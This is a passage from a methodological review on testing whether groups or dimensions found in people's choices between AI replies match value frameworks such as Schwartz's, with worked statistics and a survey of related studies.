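- Each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between different values measured by different methods (0.04 and 0.05). This and the remaining conditions concern discriminant validity, or low agreement between measures that are meant to measure different things.
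- Each bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different values measured by the same method (0.20 and 0.15).
- The values should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Testing this takes at least three values, because two values have only one relationship.

The example meets every condition that can be tested with two values. If the 0.04 and 0.05 were both 0.25, the bold figures would not change, so a researcher who had measured only tradition would still report a match. But the "tradition" choices would predict achievement scores almost as well as they predict tradition scores, so the label would be wrong or much too specific.

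In real matrices, different traits measured by the same method often correlate more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods. In one study that Campbell and Fiske review, schoolchildren's ratings of each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 across different traits, but each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In another, attitudes to one's father and one's boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews, but the interview measure of attitudes to the boss correlated at −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitudes. The 0.64 may therefore not reflect a general attitude to authority. Similarly, if the same annotators choose traditional replies and obedient ones, they may be responding to a style that the two kinds of reply share rather than to a common value.

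Measurement error can distort the comparison between cells. If the two questionnaire scores in the example correlated at 0.30, the bold 0.26 between the two measures of tradition would be too low to pass. But the questionnaire scores are more reliable than the choice scores, so error lowers their correlation less. Correcting for error raises the questionnaire correlation to 0.43 and the tradition correlation to 0.50, which is high enough to pass. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore recommend first using several indicators of each score to estimate the error-free correlations. They then test statistically whether one kind of cell is higher on average than another. For AI choices, the indicators could be separate batches of choices about the same value.

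### A study that could fail

To fill in such a matrix, researchers would have the same people complete a validated questionnaire and choose between AI replies. Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire would suit this better than the 21-item version, which is less reliable. Half the participants would answer the questionnaire first and half would choose between replies first, ideally with some days between the two tasks, because questions about tradition might make people notice it in the replies. Participants should pick a reply instead of rating each one on a slider. The questionnaire already uses ratings, and a habit of giving high ratings could by itself make two sets of ratings agree.

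The replies have to vary in values and style independently. For each prompt, researchers could write a long traditional reply, a short traditional one, a long secular one and a short secular one, then pair them so that the traditional reply is longer in exactly half the pairs. If it were longer in 70% of pairs, someone who always chose the longer reply would choose the traditional one 70% of the time and appear to hold traditional values. Adjusting for length afterwards works less well, because a noisy measure of a person's preference for length removes only part of its influence.

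The replies should differ in tradition, in several other values, and in features such as length, warmth, directness and the use of lists. If they differed only in tradition and length, an algorithm would almost certainly find tradition, whereas in ordinary preference data it has to distinguish a value dimension from other differences.

The team that extracts the clusters or dimensions shouldn't see the questionnaire answers. Before anyone links the two datasets, it would fix the number of clusters or dimensions and the axes, and register its predictions. For example, it might predict that one dimension will correlate at 0.15 or more with Schwartz's conservation values, and more strongly with them than with any other higher-order value. The study also has to be large enough that a failed prediction is informative. With 250 people, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval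 of about ±0.12, which would rule out the predicted 0.15.

If the clusters don't match the questionnaire scores, the choices may contain no information about values, or the algorithm may have extracted something else. To tell these apart, researchers could train a second model to predict the scores directly from the choices and test it on new people. If this model succeeds where the clusters fail, the choices do contain information about values, but the clusters reflect other differences. If both fail, a better clustering method is unlikely to help.

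If the participants came from several countries, the researchers would run each analysis within countries as well as between them, to avoid the ecological fallacy. They would also need to check the questionnaire for measurement invariance before comparing national averages.

### Measurement error and sample size

Measurement error makes two scores correlate less than the underlying traits do:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

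Suppose the true correlation between a value and a latent dimension is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the choices and 0.7 for the questionnaire, as in the matrix. The expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.26. If the researchers also split one of the scores into two groups at the median, they treat people just above the median like people far above it. For a normally distributed score, this multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80, reducing it to about 0.21.

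The table shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting each correlation at the usual 5% significance level. The last column applies if the researchers test 80 pairs, such as ten values against eight latent dimensions, and divide the 5% threshold by 80 to limit false positives.

| What the researchers compare | Expected correlation | People needed for one test | People needed for 80 tests |
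|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores | 0.26 | 110 | 250 |
| One score and two groups cut at the median | 0.21 | 175 | 400 |
| Two scores, after raising the reliability of the choices to 0.7 | 0.35 | 60 | 140 |

Registering one prediction in advance therefore reduces the number of participants needed by more than half. To analyse each country separately, the researchers would need this many participants in each one.

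More choices per person also improve reliability. Suppose people choose the traditional reply half the time on average, with a standard deviation between people of ten percentage points. Reliability is then 0.4 with 16 choices per person and 0.7 with 56. Only choices between replies that clearly differ in tradition count, and these are probably rare in PRISM.

### Comparing groups

Recovering a framework can mean recovering its groups, its ordering of people or its axes, and each needs a different statistic.

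| What should match | Statistic | Expected result if there is no match |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | Adjusted Rand index or adjusted mutual information | 0 on average |
| People's scores | Canonical correlation in held-out data | About 0 |
| Axes | Tucker's congruence coefficient after Procrustes rotation | Above 0, by an amount that researchers must simulate |

The Rand index looks at every pair of people and counts how often two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together. In the earlier invented example, the choices put Ana, Ben and Carla in one group and Dan, Eva and Finn in the other, while the questionnaire put Dan with the first three. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 possible pairs, or 67%. Some of this agreement is luck, since randomly reassigning people to groups of the same sizes would give 51% on average. The adjusted index removes the luck:

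adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.67 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.32

An index of 1 means the two groupings are identical. Five of the six people are in matching groups here, but randomly reassigning people to groups would produce an index at least this high 40% of the time, so the example is not evidence that the groupings match.

Adjusted mutual information applies the same kind of correction to mutual information, which measures how much knowing someone's group in one grouping reduces uncertainty about their group in the other. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when they are uneven and some are small. It also warns that such measures can favour groupings with many clusters when researchers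 search for the best match to a reference, which is a good reason to fix the number of clusters before looking at the questionnaire.

The usual null hypothesis is that the two groupings are independent and their group sizes are fixed. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes alternatives, such as comparing the result with all possible groupings that have the same number of clusters. The choice matters when groups are uneven. If both methods put 90% of a large sample in one group, groupings with these sizes agree on about 70% of pairs by chance. If one grouping is instead a random division into two groups of any size, the expected agreement is only 50%. An observed agreement of 75% would give a chance-corrected index of about 0.15 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Researchers should therefore choose the null hypothesis in advance, and fixed sizes are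 the more cautious choice here.

The adjusted Rand index can be very low even when the match is real. Suppose researchers split people at the median of each score in the sample-size example. With an observed correlation of 0.26, about 59% of people would fall on the same side for both scores, and the index would be only 0.03. Groups from two equally long batches of choices by the same people would reach just 0.07, because the choice scores have a reliability of only 0.4. Even if the true correlation were 1 instead of 0.5, measurement error would limit the index to about 0.13. Researchers should therefore judge an index against the highest value possible with their measures, and report how well each method reproduces its own results. They should also compare the scores directly, since grouping discards information.

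### Comparing people's scores

Researchers can use canonical correlation analysis to compare several latent dimensions with several values. It finds the weighted sum of the dimensions and the weighted sum of the values that correlate most strongly across people. This avoids the rotation problem, because rotating or stretching the axes changes the weights but not the correlation. With centred Schwartz scores, researchers have to drop one of the ten values, because the other nine determine its score.

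Because the method looks for the highest possible correlation, it finds a high correlation even in noise. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, models fitted to 50 people had an average correlation of 1.00 in the data used for fitting and −0.03 in new data. Researchers should therefore fit the weights using some participants and calculate the correlation using others.

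*On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to find out how many people the method needs. When the best possible correlation was 0.3, accurate estimates of the correlation and the weights took about 50 people per variable, counting both sets of variables. Eight latent dimensions and nine Schwartz values would therefore need about 850 people. With smaller samples, correlations were too high in the fitting data and too low in held-out data by a similar amount, so a weak held-out result from a small study wouldn't rule out a match.

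To simulate the null hypothesis, researchers shuffle the questionnaires among participants and repeat the whole analysis many times. If the participants come from several countries, researchers should shuffle only within each country. Otherwise, national differences alone could make the real result look significant. Each repetition also has to include any step that used both datasets.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure of an earlier study whose significance test left out such a step. That study had used canonical correlation to sort people with depression into four subtypes based on brain scans. It had first selected the brain measures that correlated best with symptoms, but its test ignored this selection. Dinga and colleagues studied 187 patients with depression or anxiety and kept 150 of 37,675 brain measures.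 The canonical correlations were again extremely high, but neither they nor the clusters were statistically significant. Their patients differed from the original ones, so this doesn't prove that the original subtypes were wrong. An analyst of preference data would make the same mistake by picking the reply features that best predict questionnaire answers and then testing the match on the same people.

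### Comparing axes

To compare axes, researchers need to describe both in terms of the same items. They can use the pairs of replies. For each pair, they calculate how strongly choosing a given reply correlates with the latent dimension, and how strongly it correlates with the questionnaire score. This produces two lists of loadings, x and y, which should come from different halves of the participants so that the same chance patterns don't appear in both. Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar the lists are:

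φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

The coefficient is 1 when the lists are proportional. It resembles a correlation, but it doesn't subtract each list's average first.

The analyst has to account for rotation before using congruence. In the example with four prompts, a "tone" axis has loadings of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a "tone plus length" axis has loadings of 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their congruence is only 0.71, although rotating the second pair of axes would reproduce the first pair exactly. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* explains why researchers should first rotate one solution towards the other. The usual method is Procrustes rotation, which turns one set of axes to fit the other as closely as possible without bending or stretching the axes.

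This rotation also makes unrelated axes look alike. If an analyst can rotate k random dimensions to match one target across n items, the expected congruence is roughly √(k/n). For eight dimensions described by their correlations with ten values, that is 0.89, which many researchers would accept as a match. With 80 pairs of replies instead of ten values, it falls to 0.32. A convincing comparison therefore needs many more items than dimensions. Researchers should also shuffle the loadings and repeat the rotation to see how much congruence chance produces.

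*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers generally agree axes don't match when the coefficient is below 0.80, but have proposed thresholds as high as 0.95. A significance test can't replace a threshold, because a coefficient below 0.80 can be significant even for factors known to differ. The coefficient is also too high when most loadings have the same sign. The paper cites a list of positive loadings for which no reordering could bring the coefficient below 0.67. To count as a match, the coefficient should therefore exceed both a threshold chosen in advance and the values that shuffled loadings produce.

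Lovik and colleagues propose a modified coefficient that ignores the signs of the loadings, which helps when someone has coded survey items backwards. This coefficient would be a poor choice here, because a dimension that scored half the traditional replies positively and the other half negatively could still appear to match tradition.

### Ruling out other explanations

Demographics, political identity, answering habits and a preference for longer replies could each explain a correlation between choices and a questionnaire. Researchers can add these to the matrix as extra rows. For example, they can give each person a length score based on their choices between replies that differ only in length. If the supposed tradition dimension correlates more strongly with this score than with the tradition questionnaire, it probably reflects a preference about length.

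They can also test whether the match remains when they hold another variable constant. Suppose the choice score correlates at 0.26 with the tradition questionnaire and at 0.30 with age, and the questionnaire correlates at 0.40 with age. The correlation among people of the same age is then

(0.26 − 0.30 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.30²)(1 − 0.40²)) = 0.16

Detecting a correlation this small takes about 300 people instead of 110.

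What such a drop means depends on the variable held constant. A taste for long answers isn't part of valuing tradition, so if a match with tradition disappears when length is held constant, the match didn't reflect that value. Age is less clear, because if growing up in an earlier period made people more traditional, holding age constant removes some of the real differences in values. Campbell and Fiske make a similar point about answering habits, which one researcher may want to remove and another to study. Researchers should report the correlation with and without the variable held constant, and decide in advance which one tests their claim.

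Political identity is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it overlaps with values in content, as it did in Sorensen and colleagues' two OpinionQA groups. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether an inferred component predicts anything that simple descriptors or a few earlier answers don't. If a cluster's members differ from other participants on Schwartz's conservation values, but the difference disappears after accounting for political identity, then "politically conservative" is a safer label than "high in conservation".

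Answering habits are easier to deal with. Some people tend to choose the first reply they see, so researchers should randomise the order. Repeating a few pairs of replies shows who chooses inconsistently. For the questionnaire, researchers can compare results from raw and centred scores.

### Labels from a language model

Researchers often skip these tests and instead ask a language model to name each cluster based on the replies its members preferred. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such names are weak evidence, because people and models often disagree about which Schwartz value a text expresses.

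In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Participants first completed a short training and passed a test. Each person rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between different sets of 19 ratings.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
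|---|---|
| One person and GPT-4o | 0.17 |
| One person and another person | 0.20 |
| One person and the average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| One person and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
| One person and a version personalised to them | 0.33 |

Epstein and colleagues caution that this measure understates agreement, because most values are rated zero for most posts, so small differences change the ranking a lot. Comparing the rows is more informative. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, but fine-tuning more than made up the difference.

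Some of the disagreements were systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were also more likely to see hedonism and humility, among other values. Researchers who name clusters could likewise read their own values into them.

Agreement was higher in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), where people chose one of Schwartz's ten values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Two people chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. But these texts were unusually clear. Two language models had labelled 43,165 texts and agreed on 14,516, and the researchers used the 100 highest-scoring of those for each value. People would probably agree less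 about ordinary chatbot replies.

Twenty models then chose the reference value 68.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 85.9%. Newer or larger models may do better, but the reference values came from the two labelling models, and both human raters supported only 61.1% of them. In about half of the errors, the model chose a neighbour of the reference value on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected by chance. The models confused some neighbours mostly in one direction, labelling universalism as benevolence 29.5% of the time but benevolence as universalism only 2.9% of the time. A model's label for one of the four higher-order values is therefore more reliable than its choice between neighbours, and a cluster it labels "benevolence" may actually reflect a preference for replies about universalism.

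These problems also affect the proposed study, because researchers need to know which values its replies express. They could have several people rate each reply and average the ratings. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the average agreed with individual raters better than another individual's ratings did.

Even a correct label describes the replies, not the people who chose them. Annotators in Community Alignment rejected advice about sustainability partly because it was irrelevant to their requests, so it would be a mistake to name a cluster of them "indifferent to nature". Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should validate value labels with people. For example, if a language model calls one of two clusters "traditional", researchers can register the prediction that its members will score higher on tradition before looking at the questionnaires.

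## What existing comparisons have found

Several studies have run part of the full test, but none of those discussed here collected both choices between AI replies and a value questionnaire from the same people, then looked for groups or dimensions in the choices alone. Studies that measured people's values directly found small links between those values and people's judgements. When an algorithm formed the groups, they matched a value framework loosely or hardly at all.

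### Countries grouped by moral choices

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. Each dilemma had two possible outcomes, which differed in features such as the age, number or species of those who would die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

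The researchers estimated how strongly people in each country preferred, for example, to spare the young over the old. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every country in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. According to KQED, the 130 countries with more than 100 respondents formed three clusters. Sophos (2018) describes their main members:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions
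- **Eastern:** Confucian societies such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic ones such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

People in the Southern cluster had a much stronger preference for sparing the young than people in the Eastern cluster, and the weakest preference of the three clusters for sparing humans over pets.

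The cultural groups in this list largely correspond to those on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and countries from the same group often ended up together. However, France was in a different cluster from the rest of Catholic Europe, and Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* places Kenya and South Africa in the Western cluster. The clusters match the map's axes less well. Confucian societies lie near the secular-rational end of one axis and most Islamic societies near the traditional end, yet the Eastern cluster contains both. The Western cluster likewise combines Protestant countries, which score high on self-expression, with Orthodox ones, which score low. With only three clusters, some of the map's groups have to be merged, but if people's moral choices followed its axes, we would expect the algorithm to merge neighbouring groups first.

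The dilemmas also forced people to choose. Someone who thought the car should ignore age could not say so, and their choices still counted towards their country's preference for the young or the old. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made this objection in 2020, and found that many people preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. Preference data have the same weakness when an annotator who finds both replies acceptable must still pick one.

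The larger limitation for our question is that the clusters are groups of countries, so treating them as types of people would be an ecological fallacy. The participants also did not complete a value questionnaire.

### Moral foundations and judgements of offensive language

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, measured both judgements and values in the same people. They recruited 4,309 participants from 21 countries in eight regions. Each participant rated on a five-point scale how offensive 35 social media comments were, along with five obviously harmless comments included as an attention check. Participants then completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers six foundations.

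The researchers used k-means to sort participants into six groups based on their questionnaire scores, not their offensiveness ratings. They therefore tested whether people with similar moral scores also judge comments alike, which is the reverse of clustering people by their ratings and then comparing their moral scores.

Davani and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means the members share a perspective that outsiders don't. They calculated the same ratio for the eight regions.

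| Grouping | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Groups significantly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.00 | 1.36 | 6 |
| Six moral groups | 0.75 | 1.46 | 1 |

Region predicted how people rated comments better than moral group did. In one moral group, members agreed with one another less than they agreed with outsiders. The most cohesive group overall was also a moral one, but the paper describes its members as high in moral concern in one passage and low in another, so we can't tell what they had in common.

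The moral groups may have done badly because they partly reflect how readily people agree with any statement. One group agreed most with the statements for all six foundations, and most of its members came from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. Another group, mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and East and Southeast Asia, agreed least with the statements for most foundations. These groups may also differ in moral concern. Clustering people on their relative priorities, as researchers do with centred Schwartz scores, could have produced more useful groups.

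An earlier analysis of the same participants found clearer links by treating the foundations as scales. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether differences in moral concern could account for part of the regional differences in offensiveness ratings. Of the six foundations, only care and purity could. Within countries, people who scored one point above their national average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

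These effects are statistically clear but small. One point is a large difference on a care scale from 1 to 5, and the offensiveness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 within regions. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. If care scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, care would explain only 1% to 2% of those individual differences. An algorithm that grouped people by their ratings would have found plenty of disagreement, but care would have explained little of it.

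A habit of giving high ratings could explain part of even this small effect. But if regional differences in that habit explained all of it, all six foundations should have helped explain the regional differences in ratings.

Davani and colleagues also compared each country's average rating with its Hofstede scores. People gave higher offensiveness ratings in countries that scored higher on uncertainty avoidance, individualism, femininity and short-term orientation. This is weak support for Hofstede's framework because the study tested six dimensions on only 21 countries. Later researchers also could not replicate two of those four dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity (the opposite of femininity).

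The D3CODE data could support the missing step, which is to group people by their ratings and compare the groups with participants' moral scores. As with PRISM, the grouping would need a model of what the comments have in common. Each person rated 35 of 4,554 comments, so two people chosen at random have rated any of the same comments only about a quarter of the time, which is too rarely for counting agreements between pairs to work.

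### Responses to realistic queries

*Value Portrait* (2025) is closer to AI preference data. People rated how similar responses to realistic queries were to their own thoughts and completed Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers correlated the ratings of each response with people's scores on each value, then used these correlations to build a test of language models. If people who value security tend to identify with a response, a model that endorses it scores higher on security.

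This is good evidence that researchers can measure a link between responses and questionnaire scores without asking a language model to label the responses. This approach also avoids the disagreements Epstein and colleagues found over which values a text expresses, because nobody has to decide what a response is about.

But the study does not look for groups or dimensions in the ratings. Its raters also judge how similar a reply is to their own thoughts, whereas preference annotators choose between two replies. Someone may recognise their own thinking in a reply about family duty and still prefer a chatbot that answers in two sentences. Similarity ratings probably reflect values more strongly than these choices do, so correlations from this method are likely to be higher than those in ordinary preference data.

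Selecting items by statistical significance raises the correlations further, because it keeps the responses most strongly correlated with values. With 50 raters per response, a correlation of 0.28 would be significant. With 100 responses and ten values, researchers would calculate 1,000 correlations, and about 50 would be at least that large, positive or negative, even if no response were related to any value. As with canonical correlation, researchers need new participants to measure how strong the real links are.

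### Schwartz's values as an ingredient

Another approach gives a model the values in advance and tests whether they help it predict choices. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict which of two Reddit comments had received more net votes in each of 45 communities. The model used Schwartz's ten values and nine aspects of style, such as humour, politeness and length.

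The researchers had a large language model rewrite comments to show more or less of each attribute while keeping the meaning. They then trained a small model on each set of rewrites to recognise the attribute. The final model combined these 19 recognisers with the text and learned how much weight to give each one in each community.

| Information available to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
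| Text only | 80.9% |
| Text and time of posting | 83.7% |
| Text, time and nine style attributes | 84.5% |
| Text, time and ten Schwartz values | 84.4% |
| Text, time and all 19 attributes | 84.9% |

Schwartz's values raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, about as much as style did and a quarter as much as the time of posting did. Adding them to the style attributes raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the two sets seem to contain much of the same information. Even in a community for American conservatives, where we might expect values to stand out, values and style each raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and using both was no better than using either alone.

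The model's attention weights also show which attributes it attends to most, and some results are plausible. In a history forum known for detailed answers, the top attributes were length and stimulation. In r/2meirl4meirl, which shares bleak jokes about everyday life, they were tradition and humour, although its members seem unlikely to be especially traditional. One possible explanation is that attention weights are always positive, so a high weight shows that the model used its recogniser for tradition, but not whether the community votes for or against traditional comments. The recogniser may also respond to something else that changed when the language model rewrote comments to sound traditional.

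Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the learned attributes directly with human annotators. They did check some of the weights against votes, and found that longer comments did better in the history forum (a correlation of 0.12) but not in a forum for animated images (−0.06). This supports the weight on length, but a weight on tradition is harder to verify because tradition can't simply be counted.

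*PrefPalette* shows that features named after Schwartz's values slightly improve predictions of votes. It can't show that an algorithm would have discovered these values, because the researchers supplied all ten. It also can't show what individual voters value, because the votes are totals for whole communities and the voters did not complete a questionnaire.

### Groups of people who rank moral statements alike

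Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, derived the value structure from people's answers but did not use AI replies. They asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by how much each deserved priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, so people could not rate everything highly.

The researchers then applied Q methodology, which uses factor analysis to group people who rank items alike, instead of the usual grouping of questionnaire items that people answer alike. Each group is described by a typical ranking. The method is closely related to clustering annotators by their choices.

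The analysis produced three typical rankings. Each statement had a label from Schwartz's theory, so we can see which values appear among each ranking's top eight statements.

| Name of the ranking | People who define it | Values of the top eight statements |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 | Universalism (3), conformity (2), tradition, security, self-direction |
| Civic Decency | 8 | Universalism (5), self-direction (3) |
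| Liberty & Accountability | 5 | Universalism (4), benevolence (3), security |

The first ranking doesn't correspond to any region of Schwartz's circle. Its top statements include honouring people who made sacrifices for their country and being free to leave a community whose values one no longer shares, which belong on opposite sides of the circle. The second ranking fits better, because its top eight statements all express universalism or self-direction, which are neighbours. Eight statements drawn at random from the 140 would all come from these two values only about 0.3% of the time. But three of the bottom eight statements also express universalism, and a pattern noticed only after looking through several lists is weak evidence.

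The study could not have recovered the whole circle of Schwartz's 19 refined values, because none of its 140 statements expresses stimulation, humility or power over resources. Only one expresses hedonism, while 42 express concern for the welfare of all people.

The researchers may have attached the names to the wrong rankings. "Liberty & Accountability" has statements about helping the vulnerable and comforting friends at the top. At the bottom are a statement against government control of information and one about holding people accountable when they benefit from unjust systems. "Civic Decency" has the freedom to choose one's partner, career and way of life at the top. The names would fit better if the first of these rankings were called "Empathic Protection" and the second "Liberty & Accountability". Experts reviewed the lists before choosing the names, which suggests that expert review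 alone isn't a sufficient check on cluster labels.

Zheng and colleagues tested stability by repeating the analysis with one person left out each time. The rankings hardly changed, with average correlations of 0.95 or higher. This shows that no single unusual person created a ranking. Finding the same three rankings in a new sample would be much stronger evidence, because any two of these analyses share at least 33 of the 35 participants. The participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and 31 of the 35 were under 35 years old.

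### Information that does not shape the clusters

Researchers have also looked for value frameworks inside language models. These results aren't evidence about annotators, because a model's internal structure can differ from the structure of people's disagreements. One study is still useful because it shows how clustering can miss information in the data.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty. The data contained 40 sentences for each foundation, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes, simple classifiers based on a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). In OLMo-2 1B, a small model, the best probe for each foundation classified all 16 of its test sentences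 correctly. With so few test sentences, the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

Each probe had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, not one foundation from another, so comparing the probes' directions gives better evidence that the model distinguishes the foundations. The average cosine similarity between those directions was about 0.26, and it would be 1 if all six probes had found the same direction.

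Reblitz-Richardson then clustered the activations for the moral sentences in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, without using the foundation labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations. The adjusted mutual information between the two, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was near zero in most of the model's 32 layers and 0.032 in the best one.

A difference between annotators can be easy to detect and still have no effect on the clusters. In a hypothetical group, half the annotators have a weight of about +1 on traditional replies and the other half about −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each half. Their weights on length are unrelated to their weights on tradition and follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

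A classifier trained on labelled examples would put its cut-off at zero on the tradition scale. The traditional and untraditional halves each average five standard deviations from that cut-off, so the classifier would make almost no mistakes. K-means uses no labels and finds the split that removes the most variance. Splitting people by tradition removes 1 unit of variance, while splitting them at the middle of the length scale removes 64% of 4 units, or about 2.5. K-means therefore separates people who like long replies from people who like short ones. Each cluster contains equal numbers of traditional and untraditional people, so the adjusted mutual information with tradition is about zero.

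This may well be true of real annotators, since those in Community Alignment disagreed more about lists than about any value. If so, clusters that don't match a value framework would show only that values are not the largest source of disagreement. The full test therefore also needs a model that predicts questionnaire scores directly from the choices.

The same study tested whether the probes' directions fell into the individualizing and binding groups of moral foundations theory. They did not, and the most consistent pair, care and sanctity, came from different groups. However, there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10, which is too high to confirm the theory. The mismatch is also only weak evidence against the theory.

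### Four axes in Claude's replies

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) reduced the values expressed by the company's chatbot, Claude, to four axes. The researchers started with 3,307 values from an earlier study and merged similar ones by hand, which left 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. Claude itself marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

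The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, then used a dimension-reduction method to find which values tend to appear together.

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
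| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

The four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after adjustment, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If the variation were spread evenly over 339 dimensions, any four would capture 1.2%. The axes therefore reflect a real pattern, but they leave out most of the variation.

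Anthropic did not compare the axes with a human value framework, and the axes don't look much like one. None runs from tradition to independence or from power to concern for others. They look more like the features that Movva and colleagues found in preference data, many of which concern directness, format and tone.

This may help explain why value dimensions are hard to find in annotators' choices. If a chatbot's replies vary mainly in warmth, caution and depth, choosing between them can reveal little about how much annotators value tradition. The inference is uncertain because the axes describe differences between conversations, while an annotator compares replies to the same prompt. The result also depends on Claude's judgement of its own replies and on the list of 339 values, and a different list could produce different axes.

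### The studies against the full test

In the Davani and *Value Portrait* studies, the same people completed a validated questionnaire and made judgements, but neither study looked for groups in the judgements. The Moral Machine and Q-sort studies found groups without defining them in advance, but they had no separate measure of people's values to compare the groups with.

| Study | What people judged | Groups or dimensions found in the judgements alone | Same people completed a value questionnaire | Result of the comparison with a framework |
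|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad et al. | Dilemmas about self-driving cars | Yes, groups of countries | No | Loose match with the map's cultural groups, poorer with its axes |
| Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness of social media comments | No, groups came from the questionnaire | Yes, moral foundations | Small links with care and purity |
| *Value Portrait* | Responses to realistic queries | No | Yes, Schwartz's values | Correlations for individual responses |
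| Li and colleagues | Reddit comments | No, researchers supplied the values | No | Values improved predictions by 0.7 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Moral statements | Yes, three typical rankings | No | At most a partial match with neighbouring Schwartz values |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Nothing, the data came from a model | No, clusters of model activations | No | Almost no match with the moral foundations |
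| Anthropic | Nothing, the data were Claude's replies | No, four axes of replies | No | No comparison made |

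## What a mismatch would show, and whether the frameworks can serve as ground truth

If a research team runs the full test and its clusters don't match Schwartz's values, one possible explanation is that values have no influence on which AI replies people choose. At least seven other explanations fit the same result. Each predicts something the team can check, and more than one may apply.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
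|---|---|
| The replies never varied in the value | The match appears when the same people choose between replies that clearly differ in it |
| Style drove the choices | Cluster members follow the style when researchers pair it with the opposite value |
| Too few choices per person | The match grows as the analysis includes more choices per person |
| Arbitrary axes or number of clusters | The dimensions together predict value scores in new people, although no single dimension matches a value |
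| Comparison at the wrong level | The match appears between country averages but not within countries, or the reverse |
| A questionnaire that works differently across groups | The match appears only in some groups, and the questionnaire's loadings differ between groups |
| Priorities that concern only AI | The clusters are stable and their members want the same thing from AI, but value scores don't predict who belongs to them |

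### Too little information in the choices

Researchers can check for a lack of variation in the replies without making new clusters. They can have several raters judge how much the replies in each candidate set differ in how traditional they are, then correlate participants' choices with their questionnaire scores separately for sets with large and small differences. If only the sets with large differences show a correlation, tradition guides choices when participants can act on it. Lack of variation is the first explanation to rule out in PRISM, where probably few sets include a traditional reply.

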